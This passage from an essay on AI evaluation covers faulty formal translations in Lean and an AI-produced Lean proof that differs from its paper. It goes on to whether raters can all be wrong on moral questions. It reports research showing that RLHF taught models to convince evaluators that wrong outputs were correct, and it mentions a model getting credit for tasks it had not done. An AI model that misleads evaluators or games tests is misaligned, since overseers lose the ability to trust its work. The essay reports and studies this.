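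A typing error can have the same effect. In a discussion between Bailey and Polu (2022), Bailey pointed out that one of OpenAI's published formal problems had an *f* where it should have had a *g*. Polu, who was presenting the work for OpenAI, agreed that this made the problem much easier but added that the proof was still valid for the statement as written.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an AI agent based on GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2 per cent of the translations as well formed, but two AI judges agreed for only 57.7 per cent that the translation had the same meaning as the original. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the rejected translations were wrong.

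Newer models make far fewer such errors. When GPT-5.2 judged translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it accepted 83 per cent of each model's translations. A further review, also by AI models, found that only 4 of the 54 translations GPT-5.2 rejected were mistranslations, so most of its rejections were wrong.

The human reviewers didn't always agree. When three of them assessed another system's translations, pairs of reviewers gave the same verdict in 75.9 to 91.1 per cent of cases. One translation didn't state a property of a function, because the type of object it used already guarantees that property. Two reviewers rejected the translation and one accepted it. They disagreed about what counts as stating the property, not about the mathematics.

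An explicit rule can reduce such disagreements. *Fyan* (2026) counts a formal statement as consistent with the original text only if it restates the text, apart from conversions that a reader sees at a glance. Rechecking 300 labelled statements by this rule changed 56 labels. But a professor sees more at a glance than a first-year student, so the rule leaves open which readers count, as with the politeness of Dora's letter.

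Lean can help with part of the comparison. Zhang and colleagues used it to show that 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations were equivalent. But an expert had first confirmed one translation in each pair, because Lean can compare code only with other code, not with an English sentence.

Even a valid Lean proof of a faithfully translated statement doesn't show that the written proof is valid. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and published a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that the two don't match. For example, one estimate in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, whereas the closest estimate in the Lean code uses five, so it is weaker.

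They show how this can happen with a simpler theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, which is true because the expression equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They wrote a bad proof that factors it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative when *x* is 0. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn the bad proof into Lean, it produced a good proof with the right factors, which Lean accepted. Lean's acceptance was therefore not evidence that the written proof was right.

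Bastounis and his colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code represents a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has checked one, and mathematicians still have to check the other.

### Training a model to win approval

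Mistakes by evaluators matter more when a company uses their marks to train a model, because the model may learn to produce whatever they mistake for a right answer. Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. The researchers gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's output was correct, and compared their verdicts with an answer key. The outputs were computer programs and answers to questions about long texts.

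After training, the models were better at convincing people that their outputs were correct, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 points for the programs.

People would presumably have caught more of the errors with more time. The answer keys may also have contained mistakes like the ones OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. But faulty keys don't easily explain the result, since the same keys were used before and after training.

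Replacing human evaluators with a program doesn't remove the problem. A model trained to pass faulty tests could learn to guess what the tests require, and GPT-5.6 Sol found ways to get credit for tasks it hadn't done. Using another AI model as the judge has its own risks, because a model trained to get GPT-5.2's approval might learn to avoid correct translations that GPT-5.2 would reject.

If the task were only to write letters that a certain group finds polite, approval would be much harder to distinguish from correctness. A rater could still misread a letter or be too tired to notice an insult. But a model that learned to write letters the group finds polite on a careful reading would have learned to write polite letters.

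### Moral verdicts

Naturalists and non-naturalists can agree about Dora's sum. They can also agree about which software repairs work, where the sign error is and how to find out whether a letter is polite in the builder's home town.

Moral questions seem different. Suppose the builder never noticed the missing ten pounds, and Dora asks the chatbot whether she may keep the money. The chatbot says she may, and all ten raters mark the answer right, but there is no sum anyone can redo to check their marks.

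The raters could still discover some mistakes. They may have assumed that the builder was rich when he can't pay his rent. Or they may also think that a builder who accidentally charges ten pounds too much has to give it back. Unless they can point to a relevant difference between the two cases, they will have to give up one of these opinions, just as the villagers couldn't trust both their misprinted chart and their pebbles. But if people who knew all the facts, and whose opinions were consistent, still agreed that Dora may keep the money, could they all be wrong?

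Naturalism doesn't settle whether the raters can all be wrong, because naturalists can disagree about which facts moral facts are. One naturalist might think that an act is wrong if the community would condemn it. On that view, the raters can't all be wrong, provided they speak for the community. Another might think that an act is wrong if it leaves people worse off overall, in which case the raters can all be wrong, and can find out by looking at how keeping the money affects Dora, the builder and anyone else. A non-naturalist would probably agree with the second naturalist that they can all be wrong.

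Or suppose raters from the community that treats flogging servants as correct approve an answer that permits a flogging. They could all be wrong unless their community's judgment settles what is correct, and naturalists can take either side of that question.

Naturalism does affect what would count as an independent check. For a naturalist who defines wrongness in terms of welfare, measuring welfare is as direct a check as running a program. A non-naturalist can accept the same measurements as evidence if she also accepts that it is wrong to leave people worse off. The two will then mark the same answers wrong and disagree only about whether that principle states what wrongness is.

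The disagreement between the naturalist and the non-naturalist has little practical effect until they meet somebody who rejects the principle. Suppose he grants that flogging makes the servants miserable but says that masters are entitled to do it. More measurements won't change his mind, because he already accepts the ones they have. The naturalist can tell him that he is wrong about what wrongness is, but he will reply that this is what they are arguing about. The non-naturalist has the same problem, because she can't show him the norm she says he is missing.

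Moral questions may still have right answers. Ben's arrows scored 34 whether or not anybody could still find out. An evaluator can report which people approved of the chatbot's answer, what they knew and whether their other opinions supported it. If she adds that the answer was right, she is making a moral judgment of her own, which she may be able to defend but can't verify in a way everyone accepts.

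This also makes it hard to know how strongly the raters' agreement indicates that they are right. Mathematicians agree on how to check an answer, so Epoch AI was able to discover that FrontierMath had far more errors than it first estimated. Nobody has a comparable way to measure how often ten people who agree about Dora's ten pounds are all wrong.
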